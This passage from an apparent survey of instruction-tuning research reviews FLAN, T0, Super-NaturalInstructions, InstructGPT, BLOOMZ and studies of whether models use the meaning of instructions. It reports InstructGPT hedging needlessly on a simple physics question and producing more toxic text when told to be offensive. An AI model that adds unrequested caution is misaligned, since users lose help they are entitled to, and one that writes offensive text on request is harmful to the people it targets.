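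The step from 5.7 to 8.03 templates also added tasks, because the 5.7 includes only templates for each dataset's intended task and the additional templates set a different one. Some of the apparent gain from more phrasings may therefore come from more tasks.

### Why the two papers disagreed about small models

Instruction tuning made Wei and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model worse at unseen tasks, but Sanh and colleagues found gains with both 11 billion and 3 billion parameters. Sanh and colleagues suggest that the base models may explain the difference. They built T0 on T5, which has an encoder that reads the whole input and a decoder that writes the output. Much of T5's pretraining consisted of filling in missing stretches of text. Wei and colleagues used LaMDA-PT, which has only a decoder and learned only to continue texts. Sanh and colleagues also suggest that T0 may have benefited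 from longer and more inventive prompt templates.

Later results fit the first explanation better. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) tuned a 3-billion-parameter T5 on the original FLAN data, which has plainer templates. The model scored 41.4% on MMLU, where guessing would get about 25%, so plain templates didn't ruin this small model. BART, which is far smaller, also improved, and it has an encoder too. But an encoder isn't strictly necessary. Min and colleagues (2021) succeeded with a 770-million-parameter, decoder-only version of GPT-2, though they trained and tested it with worked examples in the input.

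A third difference, which Sanh and colleagues don't list, is how the untuned models were prompted. Wei and colleagues gave theirs GPT-3-style inputs that suited them, while Sanh and colleagues gave theirs the same instructions as T0. If the untuned model handled those instructions badly, some of T0's gain over it may come from reading the templates better, an advantage that the FLAN comparison had largely removed. It is unclear how much of the disagreement this explains, because nobody ran both comparisons on the same model.

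### Longer instructions

FLAN and T0 use brief instructions. Those in Natural Instructions are much longer because researchers originally wrote them for the people who created the data. An entry can include a definition of the task, a list of things to avoid, and examples of good and bad answers with reasons. When other people followed these instructions on a sample of the tasks, more than 96% of their answers were right.

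BART did far worse, but the definitions clearly helped. Its average score over twelve held-out tasks was 13 without instructions, 20 with a one-sentence prompt and 30 with the definition added. On classification tasks, the scores were 0, 7 and 50. A definition lists the labels to use, which a model could hardly infer otherwise. Leaving out examples of bad answers raised BART's average from 32 to 35 and GPT-3's from 24 to 44. Instructions were still far from replacing training on the task itself, since BART models trained separately on each task's own data averaged 66.

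Eight of the 61 tasks ask for an incorrect answer, such as a wrong option for a multiple-choice question, so some early instruction tuning already trained models to give wrong answers on request. On two such tasks held out of training, instructions raised the ROUGE-L score only from 21 to 25. But ROUGE-L works poorly here because it rewards word overlap with the reference answer. If the right answer is "two hours" and the reference wrong answer is "ten hours", a model that writes "two hours" gets partial credit, while one that writes "a fortnight", which is wrong as requested, gets none.

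In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) extended the collection to 1,616 tasks in 76 categories, contributed by 88 people. The definitions average 57 words, compared with 25 for PromptSource and 8 for FLAN. The researchers withheld 12 whole categories for testing and also removed any training task that shared a source dataset with a test task, which left 757 training tasks and 119 test tasks in English.

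Their model, Tk-Instruct, is an 11-billion-parameter T5 tuned on this data. It scored 62.0 in ROUGE-L on the English test tasks, against 52.1 for InstructGPT and 45.0 for GPT-3, both many times larger. A model trained on the test tasks scored 74.3. Each input included two worked examples along with the task definition, so these tests were not zero-shot. Copying the answer from one of the examples would have scored 28.5.

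T0 did surprisingly badly on the same benchmark. It scored 32.3, barely above its base model's 30.2, although it had coped well with four unseen types of task in earlier tests. Wang and colleagues suspect that their instructions differed too much in style from the ones T0 had trained on. Another possible reason is that their test required written answers, whereas Sanh and colleagues had ranked listed options.

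A smaller experiment supports the point about style. Wang and colleagues trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on different parts of the instructions and tested each with a definition alone. The version trained only on definitions scored 45.0, the one trained on definitions and pairs of worked examples scored 42.1, and the one trained only on pairs of examples scored 22.4. The models seem to have learned to use whatever kind of instruction they were trained on, but little about the other kind.

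### Adding more tasks

Wang and colleagues found that the score on unseen tasks grew log-linearly with the number of training tasks, so each doubling added roughly the same number of points. When they added examples of the same tasks instead, the score levelled off at 64 examples per task, or about 48,000 in all. Training on more tasks could also make up for a smaller model. A mid-sized T5 trained on 757 tasks scored 48.0, and a 3-billion-parameter T5 trained on 128 tasks scored 48.4.

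Google's Flan 2022 collection combined the FLAN data, P3 and Super-NaturalInstructions with dialogue, programming and step-by-step reasoning data, for a total of more than 1,800 tasks. Chung and colleagues introduced it in 2022 to tune models as large as the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. To study its components, Longpre and colleagues tuned T5 models of five sizes on random selections of tasks, ranging from 8 tasks to more than 1,800. Scores on tasks from the training data peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined slightly, while scores on MMLU kept rising log-linearly with the number of tasks in all but the smallest model.

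"Held out" is a weaker condition in this experiment than it was for FLAN. MMLU was not in the tuning data, but other question-answering datasets were, so the experiment is closer to the Rotten Tomatoes test than to a test on an unseen type of task.

A count of tasks can also mislead, since each paper defines a task differently. Longpre and colleagues tuned the same 3-billion-parameter T5 on several collections separately. Super-NaturalInstructions has more than 1,500 tasks, yet the model tuned on it scored only 35.6% on MMLU. The model scored 41.4% when tuned on the 62 datasets of the original FLAN, 46.1% on P3, and 50.3% on all the collections combined. Longpre and colleagues relay a suggestion that the unusual input format of Super-NaturalInstructions limits its benefit elsewhere. That would mirror T0's result on the Super-NaturalInstructions benchmark. Each collection seems to prepare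 a model best for tests in its own format, and a collection that mixes formats has an advantage regardless of its number of tasks.

Swapping a task's input and output, for example by supplying an answer and asking for the question, was an easy way to add variety to the training data. When Longpre and colleagues removed the swapped examples, the MMLU score fell from 50.3% to 41.7%, but scores on tasks from the training data didn't change. Including worked examples in some of the training inputs also helped, even on tests without worked examples.

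### Variety or quantity

The early experiments mostly suggest that variety of tasks matters more than quantity of examples, and work from 2025 supports this. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) says that the diversity and quality of the data limit how far the tuning generalises. Diversity is hard to define, so *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (2025) built 53 tuning datasets, trained models on them and checked which measures of diversity predicted the results. The best was a new measure that accounts for how much the examples differ from each other and how densely they cover the available information. Choosing data to maximise this measure also worked better than existing ways of selecting diverse data, so the link is probably not a coincidence. However, these results concern performance after tuning in general, which is a broader goal than success on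 an unseen type of task.

Varying the instructions themselves has helped less consistently. It did almost nothing for FLAN and helped T0 somewhat. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that varying the prompts during training greatly improved performance on new variants of the instructions in two games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and a card game called General Points. In Sokoban, the prompts were varied using a vocabulary of random words. Earlier work had found that models fine-tuned on such games failed when the instructions changed.

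These findings are compatible. A model trained on one game with one fixed instruction can ignore the instruction, because it never affects the right answer. In a mixture of sixty datasets, the instruction already matters because it distinguishes the tasks, so rewording it adds less. FLAN's figures fit this explanation, since additional templates had a slight effect when each cluster contained one dataset and none when it contained four. The 2025 result came from testing on the same games used in training, so it concerns new instructions for a familiar task and can't be extended to unseen tasks.

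How well a model follows a new instruction may depend heavily on how closely the task resembles those it was trained on. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on four selections of FLAN-style data and tested it on two inference datasets. The first selection included the test task, the second a different inference task, the third no inference tasks, and the fourth only tasks that require writing longer text. Scores tended to fall as the training tasks became less similar to the test task. With only two test tasks, the trend wasn't statistically significant, but it agrees with what Mishra and colleagues had seen in BART four years earlier. Adding random tasks to a training mixture may help partly because it makes the mixture more likely to include a task similar to the new one.

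### Test tasks in the pretraining data

All these splits apply only to the fine-tuning data. The base model was pretrained on a large part of the web, which may include the test examples.

Wei and colleagues checked whether FLAN's test examples overlapped with its pretraining data. They flagged any example that shared a run of words with that data, usually about 13 words long, and compared the model's score on the unflagged examples with its score on all of them. For RTE, 183 of 277 examples were unflagged, and the two scores were almost identical. Across the datasets, FLAN did not tend to score worse on unflagged examples, though its score dropped slightly on PIQA (about 2%) and ReCoRD, a reading dataset (about 3%). Both ask for the best continuation of a text, and pretraining on that text could easily help.

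The check found few clean examples in some datasets, including only 14 of 1,000 in the first part of ANLI. Most of the overlap was in the passages, which come from Wikipedia, not in the hypotheses the model had to judge. Seeing a passage beforehand helps a model much less than seeing the question with its answer. But the check looks for exact matches, so it would miss reworded examples.

A model can get plenty of practice at a task during pretraining without seeing any test examples. Sanh and colleagues point out that quiz pages on the web amount to training data for answering trivia questions, and they believe such material accounts for much of what base models can do zero-shot. They checked that T0's held-out data had not leaked through the pretraining corpus, but such a check can't show that natural language inference or pronoun resolution was new to the model.

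Outsiders often can't check whether a model was trained on the tasks used to test it. Wang and colleagues note that they don't know whether InstructGPT had trained on their test tasks, because OpenAI has not released its data. Bigoulaeva and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with the pretraining data of LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and did not test for contamination. P3 and the Flan data have made checking harder because they are on the public web. A base model pretrained in the past few years may have been trained on thousands of inference problems in the same templates that were new to T0 when it was tested. Inference would then not be an unseen task for that model, even if it were left out of fine-tuning.

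## Requests from new users: InstructGPT

Even the held-out tasks in the FLAN and T0 experiments were research tasks with a fixed format and a reference answer, whereas OpenAI's customers typed whatever they wanted done. Ouyang and colleagues tested how well InstructGPT handled such requests by having people judge its answers to prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to its training data.

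The customer behind each test prompt was therefore new, but the task didn't have to be. Suppose two customers ask for Facebook advertisements, one for a pram and the other for a cot. If only the first customer's prompts are in the training data, the second customer's request counts as new. A split like FLAN's would have kept all requests for advertisements out of the training data. The customer split tests whether the model will satisfy the next person who uses it, which is a more practical question.

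### The prompts

Most of the customers' prompts came from the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, where OpenAI warned users that it might train on what they typed. The researchers removed near-duplicates and kept at most about 200 prompts per customer. Customers rarely gave plain GPT-3 instructions of this kind, so about 40 contractors, known as labellers, wrote the first prompts. They based some of them on the uses that people had described when applying for access.

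| Training stage | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations (written responses) | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Rankings for the reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

The demonstrations contain fewer distinct instructions than prompts, because labellers often wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers made several training prompts from it by choosing different examples each time. For the rankings, labellers ordered between four and nine responses to each prompt, so a single prompt gives between 6 and 36 pairs to learn from.

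Labellers also sorted the customers' prompts by use. Generation, meaning writing something new such as a story or an advertisement, made up 45.6%, so the tenant's letter about the deposit would have been a typical request. Questions without a source text made up 12.4%, brainstorming 11.2%, chat 8.4%, rewriting 6.6% and summarisation 4.2%. Classification, such as deciding whether a tweet is positive, made up only 3.5%.

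### What the labellers preferred

The largest InstructGPT model had the same size (175 billion parameters) and pretraining as GPT-3, but labellers preferred its answers in 85% of comparisons (± 3 points). They even preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full-sized GPT-3.

A base model does better with worked examples, so Ouyang and colleagues also tested GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt before each request. Two of them each spent an hour looking for a good prompt, and they used the one that scored best with the reward model. InstructGPT still won 71% of the time. The results were much the same on requests that customers had sent to GPT-3, so InstructGPT's advantage didn't depend on requests written for an instruction-tuned model.

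Labellers may prefer an answer for its style or accuracy as well as for following the instruction, so they also recorded whether each answer attempted the right task and kept to explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs. InstructGPT did both more often than GPT-3. In tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

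None of these judgements came from the customers. A labeller can see whether a letter to a landlord is firm and polite, but can't know whether the tenant would have sent it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeller may misread what the user wanted.

The researchers checked whether InstructGPT had merely learned the preferences of the labellers who produced its training data. A second group of labellers, who had produced none of that data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. In a related test, the researchers divided the original labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the rankings of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The reward models picked the preferred response 69.6% of the time for the held-out labellers and 72.4% for the labellers they were trained on, compared with 50% for guessing. The labellers agreed with one another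 only about 73% of the time, so there was little room to do better.

This is good evidence that the results don't depend on a few individuals. It is weaker evidence about the public, because the second group came from the same two hiring agencies as the first and did the same paid work.

### FLAN and T0 data on customers' requests

Ouyang and colleagues also tested how well research datasets prepare a model for such requests. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the FLAN data and, separately, on a sample of the T0++ data, using roughly a million examples each. They kept the version of each model that scored highest on their reward model. Longer training would probably not have helped, since the FLAN model's reward stopped rising after about 400,000 examples.

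Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN-trained model 78% of the time and to the T0-trained model 79% of the time. The paper gives two explanations. First, researchers like tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of what customers wanted. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, research datasets rarely contain inputs as varied as those of real users.

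Both explanations concern the data, but InstructGPT also had the advantage of RLHF. A fairer comparison is with the model that OpenAI trained only on demonstrations. It learned from fewer than 13,000 prompts, yet the FLAN model won only 29.8% of comparisons with it and the T0 model 26.8%. The training method was essentially the same, so most of this difference must come from the data. Some of it may come from the labellers who judged the answers, since they belonged to the team that wrote the demonstrations and may have preferred answers like their own.

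Both GPT-3 models trained on the academic collections handled customers' requests better than plain GPT-3. But training on a million research examples helped only about as much as adding well-chosen few-shot text to the prompt. Success on a held-out research task is therefore poor evidence that a model will handle an ordinary request well.

Training on customers' requests, in turn, did not prepare the model well for some research tasks. On DROP, a set of reading questions that often require counting or arithmetic, the zero-shot score fell from 27.5 for GPT-3 to 15.2 for InstructGPT. OpenAI had mixed some ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning to limit such losses, and without it the score would have fallen slightly further. InstructGPT also scored well below the much smaller Tk-Instruct on the research tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the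 broadest instruction-following model would learn from both customers' requests and research tasks.

### The claim about other languages and code

At least 96% of InstructGPT's training prompts were in English, possibly over 99%, and few involved code. The model could still follow some instructions in French and answer questions about programs. Ouyang and colleagues took this as a sign that it had generalised the notion of "following instructions".

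The researchers supported this with two hand-picked prompts, the frog story and the question about code, and did not measure how often the model succeeded. They report that InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in other languages, and that its answer about the code wasn't quite correct. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement that made InstructGPT the default for customers, describes it as trained to follow instructions in English. So the examples show that such transfer was possible, but not that users could rely on it.

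### BLOOMZ and mT0

Later in 2022, Sutawika, Biderman and colleagues, in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2022), measured transfer between languages. They began with two multilingual base models. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and learned from text in 46 languages, while mT5, a relative of T5 with 13 billion parameters, learned from 101. They tuned both on three collections:

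- P3, which is in English throughout;
- xP3, which adds datasets in other languages but keeps the instructions in English, so that English makes up 39% of the data;
- xP3mt, which also includes machine translations of the instructions.

The tuned versions of BLOOM and mT5 are called BLOOMZ and mT0, respectively. As with T0, the researchers tested the models on inference, coreference resolution and sentence completion, which they had held out of training.

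Tuning on P3, whose data is all in English, raised BLOOM's score for sentence completion in several languages by more than half. But only the material in this test was in other languages. The instructions were in English, whereas the frog prompt's instruction was in French.

When Sutawika and colleagues translated the instructions too, BLOOMZ did much worse on XNLI, an inference dataset in many languages on which guessing would score 33%. It scored 53.0% with English instructions and 40.4% with instructions that people had translated. Tuning on xP3mt raised the score with translated instructions to 43.9% but lowered the score with English ones to 49.0%. On two datasets that ask for the likeliest continuation of a text, machine-translating the instructions lowered BLOOMZ's scores by less than three points. A model may hardly need the instruction for such tasks, as FLAN's results on HellaSwag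 suggested, but the instruction probably mattered more on XNLI.

Scores on XNLI also rose in languages that weren't deliberately included in the training data, such as Thai. BLOOM's pretraining data accidentally contained small amounts of these languages, including what the researchers estimate to be about 20 million tokens of Thai. That is very little for a language model, but it means Thai wasn't completely new to BLOOM.

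The results for code were less encouraging. In HumanEval, a model must complete a Python function from its description. BLOOM solved 15.5% of these problems on the first attempt. BLOOMZ, which is BLOOM tuned on xP3, solved 12.1%, although xP3 includes some code. When BLOOM was tuned on P3 instead, which lacks the code datasets added for xP3, it solved 6.1%. mT0 solved none because mT5, the model it was tuned from, was not pretrained on code.

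Sutawika and colleagues attribute part of the loss to the length of answers. Most answers in xP3 are one sentence or less, and BLOOMZ wrote solutions with 70% fewer characters than BLOOM's. When they prevented the model from stopping early, its score on a translation task rose by nine points. A tendency toward short answers may also help explain why OpenAI's labellers preferred InstructGPT to the models tuned on FLAN and T0 data, since most customer requests called for open-ended writing.

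HumanEval doesn't directly test the claim about InstructGPT, because completing a function is close to what a base model already does, while InstructGPT had to answer a question about a program. The results do show that training on prose instructions can make a model worse at code. Later collections such as xP3 and Flan 2022 include code, so later models' skill with code isn't evidence of transfer either.

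### English-only tuning under closer inspection

Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024) tested the claim about languages more directly in *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*. They tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, which had learned mostly from English text, on 15,000 English instructions. They then gave it everyday requests in English, French, Portuguese and Russian. Fluent speakers scored the answers to 30 of these requests from 0 to 2.

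Average helpfulness was 1.77 in English and 1.35 in the other three languages. The model nearly always replied in the right language, with a score of 1.87, and its answers were usually fluent. But factual accuracy fell from 1.80 in English to 1.46 in the other languages, and the model invented rules when it explained American sports in them. The model's ability to follow instructions seems to have transferred better than the knowledge it needed to carry them out.

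This success depended on the details of training. When the researchers trained the model on only 1,000 carefully chosen English examples, helpfulness in the other languages fell to 0.94 and the score for replying in the right language fell to 1.27, although the English results remained good. A learning rate that was too high, meaning that each training step changed the model too much, also made it slip into English. InstructGPT's English replies to instructions in other languages may have had a similar cause.

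Chirkova and Nikoulina also added requirements to the requests, such as a style or a number of items. On average, the model met them 62% of the time in English and 65% of the time in Russian, but the two languages differed widely on some requirements. When asked for a web page, the model produced one in 57% of the English cases and only 14% of the Russian ones.

### What later models do in other languages

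Newer tests use requirements that a program can check, such as a word the answer must contain. In *IndicIFEval* (2026), Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues gave many models the same 321 prompts in English and in 14 South Asian languages. Native speakers had checked the translations. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which each model met every requirement.

| Model | English | Average of 14 other languages |
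|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5 | 95.0 | 88.9 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 91.6 | 72.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 81.6 | 38.2 |

The strongest models kept most of their ability to follow instructions, while the small Llama lost more than half. These models had all trained on far more varied data than InstructGPT, often in many languages, so the table shows how well they work, not how much of that ability transferred from English.

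Translation can cause part of the gap in tests like this one. Jayakumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which machine-translated tests understated accuracy by 7 to 22%, largely because they kept requirements that make sense only in English, such as writing in capital letters. Jayakumar's team adapted its own prompts to avoid this.

A change of language also seems to hurt instruction following more than knowledge. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) compared each model's best and worst scores across English, French and Spanish. For Qwen3-8B, the difference was 31 points on checkable instructions, 5 on exam questions and 3 on reading comprehension. The other five models also had a larger gap on instructions than on either exam questions or reading, although all three languages are plentiful on the web. The best model in English may not be the best in other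 languages. In *M-IFEval* (2025), GPT-4o led in English, but o1 and Claude Sonnet did better on the French, Japanese and Spanish tests.

Commercial models now reply in the wrong language less often, but they still do it occasionally. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) found Latin letters where there should have been none in 0.35% of Claude Sonnet 4's responses, 0.67% of GPT-5's and 5.07% of an open Qwen3 model's. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports that some open models still don't consistently answer in the language of the prompt. Several others do, but reason almost entirely in English before answering.

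Translating English training data, an obvious remedy, can make models worse at following instructions. In *EuroAlpaca*, Sant, Luque and Escolano (2026) tuned four small models in 50 European languages. Training on direct machine translations made the models' answers more similar to reference answers but lowered their accuracy on checkable instructions by 29.8% relative to the original models. Translation had broken some of the tasks. For example, a translation program may correct the mistake in a sentence that the model is supposed to correct, and a text of exactly ten English words rarely has ten words in Finnish.

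Sant and colleagues used a larger language model to decide which parts to translate, which to leave alone and which examples to rewrite. It rewrote about a fifth of the examples. Training on the result raised accuracy by 12.9% over the untouched models. Some of that gain may come from the larger model's better writing, because it also edited the finished examples. The loss from direct translation is easier to interpret. It suggests that models learn to disregard requirements when the answers in their training data don't meet them.

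### Where InstructGPT went wrong

InstructGPT also made simple mistakes in English. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that a sock helps the brain to leave its altered state. It answered the question as worded, but not in the way a sensible user would want. Ouyang and colleagues' guidelines for the final evaluation told labellers that an answer should refute a false premise. They suspect that the model accepted false premises because few training prompts contained any.

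InstructGPT also hedged too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. The researchers had told labellers to reward modesty about what one knows, and they think the reward model learned to do the same.

InstructGPT also struggled with requests that combined several constraints, such as one for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France, and with requests for a summary in a specified number of sentences. About a quarter of the prompts that labellers examined contained an explicit constraint, and later researchers built benchmarks around such constraints.

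### Offensive on request

One result that worried OpenAI is also some of the clearest evidence that InstructGPT responded to its instructions. Ouyang and colleagues had models complete 5,000 sentence openings, many of them already unpleasant, and used an automatic tool to score the toxicity of the completions from 0 to 1. They ran the test with no instruction, with an instruction to be respectful, and with an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible.

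| Instruction | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Be maximally biased and offensive | 0.285 | 0.400 |

GPT-3 and InstructGPT were equally toxic without an instruction. InstructGPT became less toxic when asked to be polite and more toxic when asked to be offensive, whereas GPT-3 hardly changed when asked to be polite and became only slightly more toxic when asked to be offensive. The sentence openings were the same in all three conditions, so they can't explain the difference.

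The model trained only on demonstrations scored 0.256 when told to be offensive, so the rankings and reinforcement learning probably account for much of the difference. Scores also varied with model size, but did not rise steadily with it. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored 0.263 and the 6-billion-parameter one scored 0.512, which was higher than the largest model's score.

OpenAI wanted InstructGPT to be less toxic than GPT-3, but here the model followed an instruction that went against that aim. This is less surprising given that OpenAI's ranking guidelines for training had labellers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. The order changed only for the final evaluation. OpenAI acknowledged that better instruction following could make its models easier to misuse, and said the remedy was to have them refuse some instructions. Being offensive on request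 is different from giving a wrong answer on request, which other researchers tested with negated instructions.

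## Whether models use the meaning of an instruction

When Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT to be offensive, it became more offensive, so the wording of that instruction clearly had an effect. Scores on held-out tasks are weaker evidence, because a model can pick the right answer without using the instruction at all. Anyone who concludes from those scores that FLAN or T0 learned to follow new instructions relies on an argument like this:

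1. The fine-tuning data contained nothing from the test task.
2. Scores on that task rose after instruction tuning.
3. The rise depended on having instructions in the training data.
4. The tuned model responds to what an instruction means, and not just to cues such as the format of the input or the answer words on offer.
5. Therefore, the model has learned to follow new instructions.

The first three steps are fairly secure, apart from the doubt about what the models saw in pretraining. FLAN did much better than a model trained without instructions. But all three steps could hold for a model that doesn't use the meaning of its instructions. The training data might contain many inputs in which two passages come before "Yes or no?" and the answer is usually "yes" when the passages agree. A model that learned this pattern could do well on natural language inference, whatever question the template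 asks.

When Sanh and colleagues presented T0, they called the fourth step the leading explanation for the success of prompts, but wrote that they "remain agnostic as to why prompts support generalization". They claimed only that prompts are a natural format for training on many tasks, and that such training helps with tasks held out of it.

### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

One reason for their caution was an experiment in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021), which gave models deliberately bad instructions. Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 templates of five kinds for natural language inference. The model always had to choose between "yes" and "no".

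| Kind of template | Example of the text added to the premise and hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Instructive | Are we justified in saying that "…"? |
| Moderately misleading | Can that be paraphrased as: "…"? |
| Extremely misleading | Is this a sports news? |
| Irrelevant | A remark about boiling bonito flakes for stock |
| Null | Nothing |

A model that uses the meaning of the question should do best with the instructive templates.

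In most of the tests, Webson and Pavlick first fine-tuned the models on up to 256 labelled examples written in one of the templates. GPT-3 instead received its examples in the input. They compared eight models, ranging from 235 million to 175 billion parameters. None did significantly better with instructive templates than with irrelevant ones. Six did significantly better with instructive templates than with at least one of the misleading kinds, but the kind that hurt more differed between models. Seven did worse when the template added no text, so the words in the templates did affect their performance.

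Labelled examples can reveal the task, though. Someone who has seen 32 pairs of sentences with the right answers knows what the tester wants and can ignore a strange question, even if they understood it. The zero-shot results are harder to explain this way, and they are mixed. The 3-billion-parameter T0 did about as well with misleading and irrelevant templates as with instructive ones. The 11-billion-parameter T0 did better with instructive templates than with irrelevant or extremely misleading ones, but not better than with moderately misleading ones. T0++, which was trained on more datasets, did significantly better with instructive templates than with any other kind.

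That looks like progress, but T0++ still did suspiciously well with some bad instructions. It scored 78% on RTE when the instruction was to judge whether the hypothesis was grammatically correct, the same as with a sensible question. All the sentences in RTE are grammatical, so if T0++ had judged grammar, it would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%.

Webson and Pavlick also tested 13 sets of answer words. Some mean much the same as "yes" and "no", such as "agree" and "disagree". Others are arbitrary, such as "cat" and "dog", or reversed, so that "no" means that the hypothesis follows. The answer words mattered far more than the template. After 32 training examples, ALBERT, the smallest model, had a median accuracy 22.2 percentage points higher with "yes" and "no" than with those words reversed. The 3-billion-parameter T0 learned faster when the template asked whether the paragraph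 started with "the" and the answers were "yes" and "no" than when the template asked a sensible question and the answers were "cat" and "dog".

This is partly encouraging, because a model that ignored meaning altogether would learn a reversed "no" as easily as an ordinary one. But the meaning that mattered was that of the answer words, and the models depended on those words too narrowly. They learned much more slowly with "agree" and "disagree" than with "yes" and "no", and needed 256 examples to close the gap.

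Instruction-tuned models are still sensitive to superficial changes in format. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) found that changing only the labels on multiple-choice options, among letters, numbers and Roman numerals, caused statistically significant drops in accuracy.

### How people respond to bad instructions

T0++ scored 72% with a template that put only a complaint about Middle English inflections between the two sentences. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) found that people did even better with an irrelevant instruction. Webson and Pavlick had assumed that people would do badly, and found it difficult to imagine a person scoring as high as T0++.

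The study recruited participants online and excluded 93 who had finished implausibly fast. Each participant answered a single test question before seeing any others, so that earlier questions could not reveal the task. T0++, Flan-T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received the same questions. When the instruction was the complaint about inflections, people gave the answer that would be correct for natural language inference 79% of the time, and the models did so 67% to 83% of the time. Given two sentences and a choice between "yes" and "no", people apparently check whether the second follows from the first unless told otherwise, so a model that does the same has not misunderstood the instruction.

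The misleading instructions gave a different result. Webson and colleagues tested them on sentence pairs where following the instruction and doing inference lead to opposite answers. In one pair, the first sentence says that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female a doe, and the second says that a female rabbit is called a buck. If the instruction asks whether the sentences share many words, the answer is "yes", but the answer for inference is "no" because the second sentence doesn't follow from the first.

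People generally did the task they were given. T0++ and Flan-T5 tended to do inference regardless of the instruction, and so did GPT-3.5 to a lesser extent. GPT-4 behaved most like people, but its results varied widely between templates. When asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, GPT-4 gave the inference answer every time, while people never did.

The human comparison therefore answers the criticism based on irrelevant templates but strengthens the one based on misleading templates. T0++ is the most striking case because it performed natural language inference instead of the task in the instruction, even though its fine-tuning data contained no inference datasets.

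Webson and colleagues also ran a small pilot study in which students answered 32 questions and learned after each one whether they were right. The researchers always marked answers by the rules of inference, whatever the instruction. One student told to judge paraphrases soon worked out the real criterion. Another, told to judge grammar, remained confused and scored much lower. People, too, can override an instruction when the feedback contradicts it, so it is less surprising that templates made little difference to models trained on labelled examples.

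### Training on emptied definitions

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, altered the instructions during training as well. They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 on Super-NaturalInstructions by the same method as Tk-Instruct. They cut each definition down to a list of the permitted labels for classification tasks and deleted it for most other tasks. A model trained and tested this way scored almost the same on held-out tasks as one given the full definitions, with either 10 or 800 training examples per task.

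A related experiment kept the definitions but replaced the worked example in each training input with one whose answer had the right form but was wrong. With up to 50 training examples per task, this made almost no difference. With 200, the model trained on correct worked examples did slightly better.

If neither the definitions nor the correctness of the examples mattered much, something else must have raised the scores. Kung and Peng compared their model with a program that guesses at random among the permitted labels. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference on held-out classification tasks.

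| System | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| T5 before tuning | 12.8 |
| Random guessing among permitted labels | 42.6 |
| T5 tuned on 1 example per task | 43 |
| T5 tuned on 200 examples per task | 52 |

Before tuning, only 27% of T5's answers were permitted labels. One training example per task raised this to 97%. A system given only the list of permitted labels could therefore achieve about 30 points of T5's eventual 39-point gain.

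The same analysis helps to explain why T0 did so badly on this benchmark when Wang and colleagues tested it. T0 lost marks mostly for the form of its answers. Only about 65% of its answers to classification tasks were permitted labels, and it matched the reference 34.0% of the time, less often than the random guesser. When Kung and Peng forced it to choose among the permitted labels, its score rose to 51.3%, ahead of the small Tk-Instruct model's 47.1%.

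### What format cannot explain

There are three reasons to think that models improved partly by learning the format and partly by using the meaning of the instructions.

The models that Kung and Peng trained on emptied definitions were still given two correct worked examples in every input. The models may have inferred the task from these examples, so the definition could have been redundant even for a model able to use it. Wang and colleagues had found that a model trained on definitions alone can make considerable use of them.

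Rank classification also removes the problem of format, since researchers compare only the permitted answers. T0 still beat its base model on all eleven held-out datasets under this test, and random guessing would not have produced that improvement. Learning which labels are allowed therefore cannot explain all of it. But the result does not establish that T0 used the meaning of the questions, because tuning might have corrected a bias towards one answer word or strengthened a tendency to check whether one sentence supports another.

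The third reason comes from Kung and Peng's tests of Alpaca, which had been trained on a much wider range of machine-written instructions. They gave it the same held-out tasks with full and emptied definitions, without further training.

| Type of task | Full definition | Emptied definition |
|---|---|---|
| Classification (exact matches) | 45.1 | 41.7 |
| Writing (ROUGE-L) | 44.4 | 34.8 |

Alpaca lost little on classification, where the list of labels remained, but almost ten points on tasks that required writing. This makes sense because a list of labels narrows down the task a lot, whereas requests to write a question or a summary may come with very similar material. A model therefore depends less on the meaning of an instruction when the rest of the input reveals more about the task. Classification tasks, which dominated the early tests, are poorly suited to detecting this dependence.

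The later *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) changes only the opening line of each prompt. It keeps the material the same, and also a separate line that specifies the answer format, such as a single letter, so that differences in format cannot interfere.

### Changing what the answer words stand for

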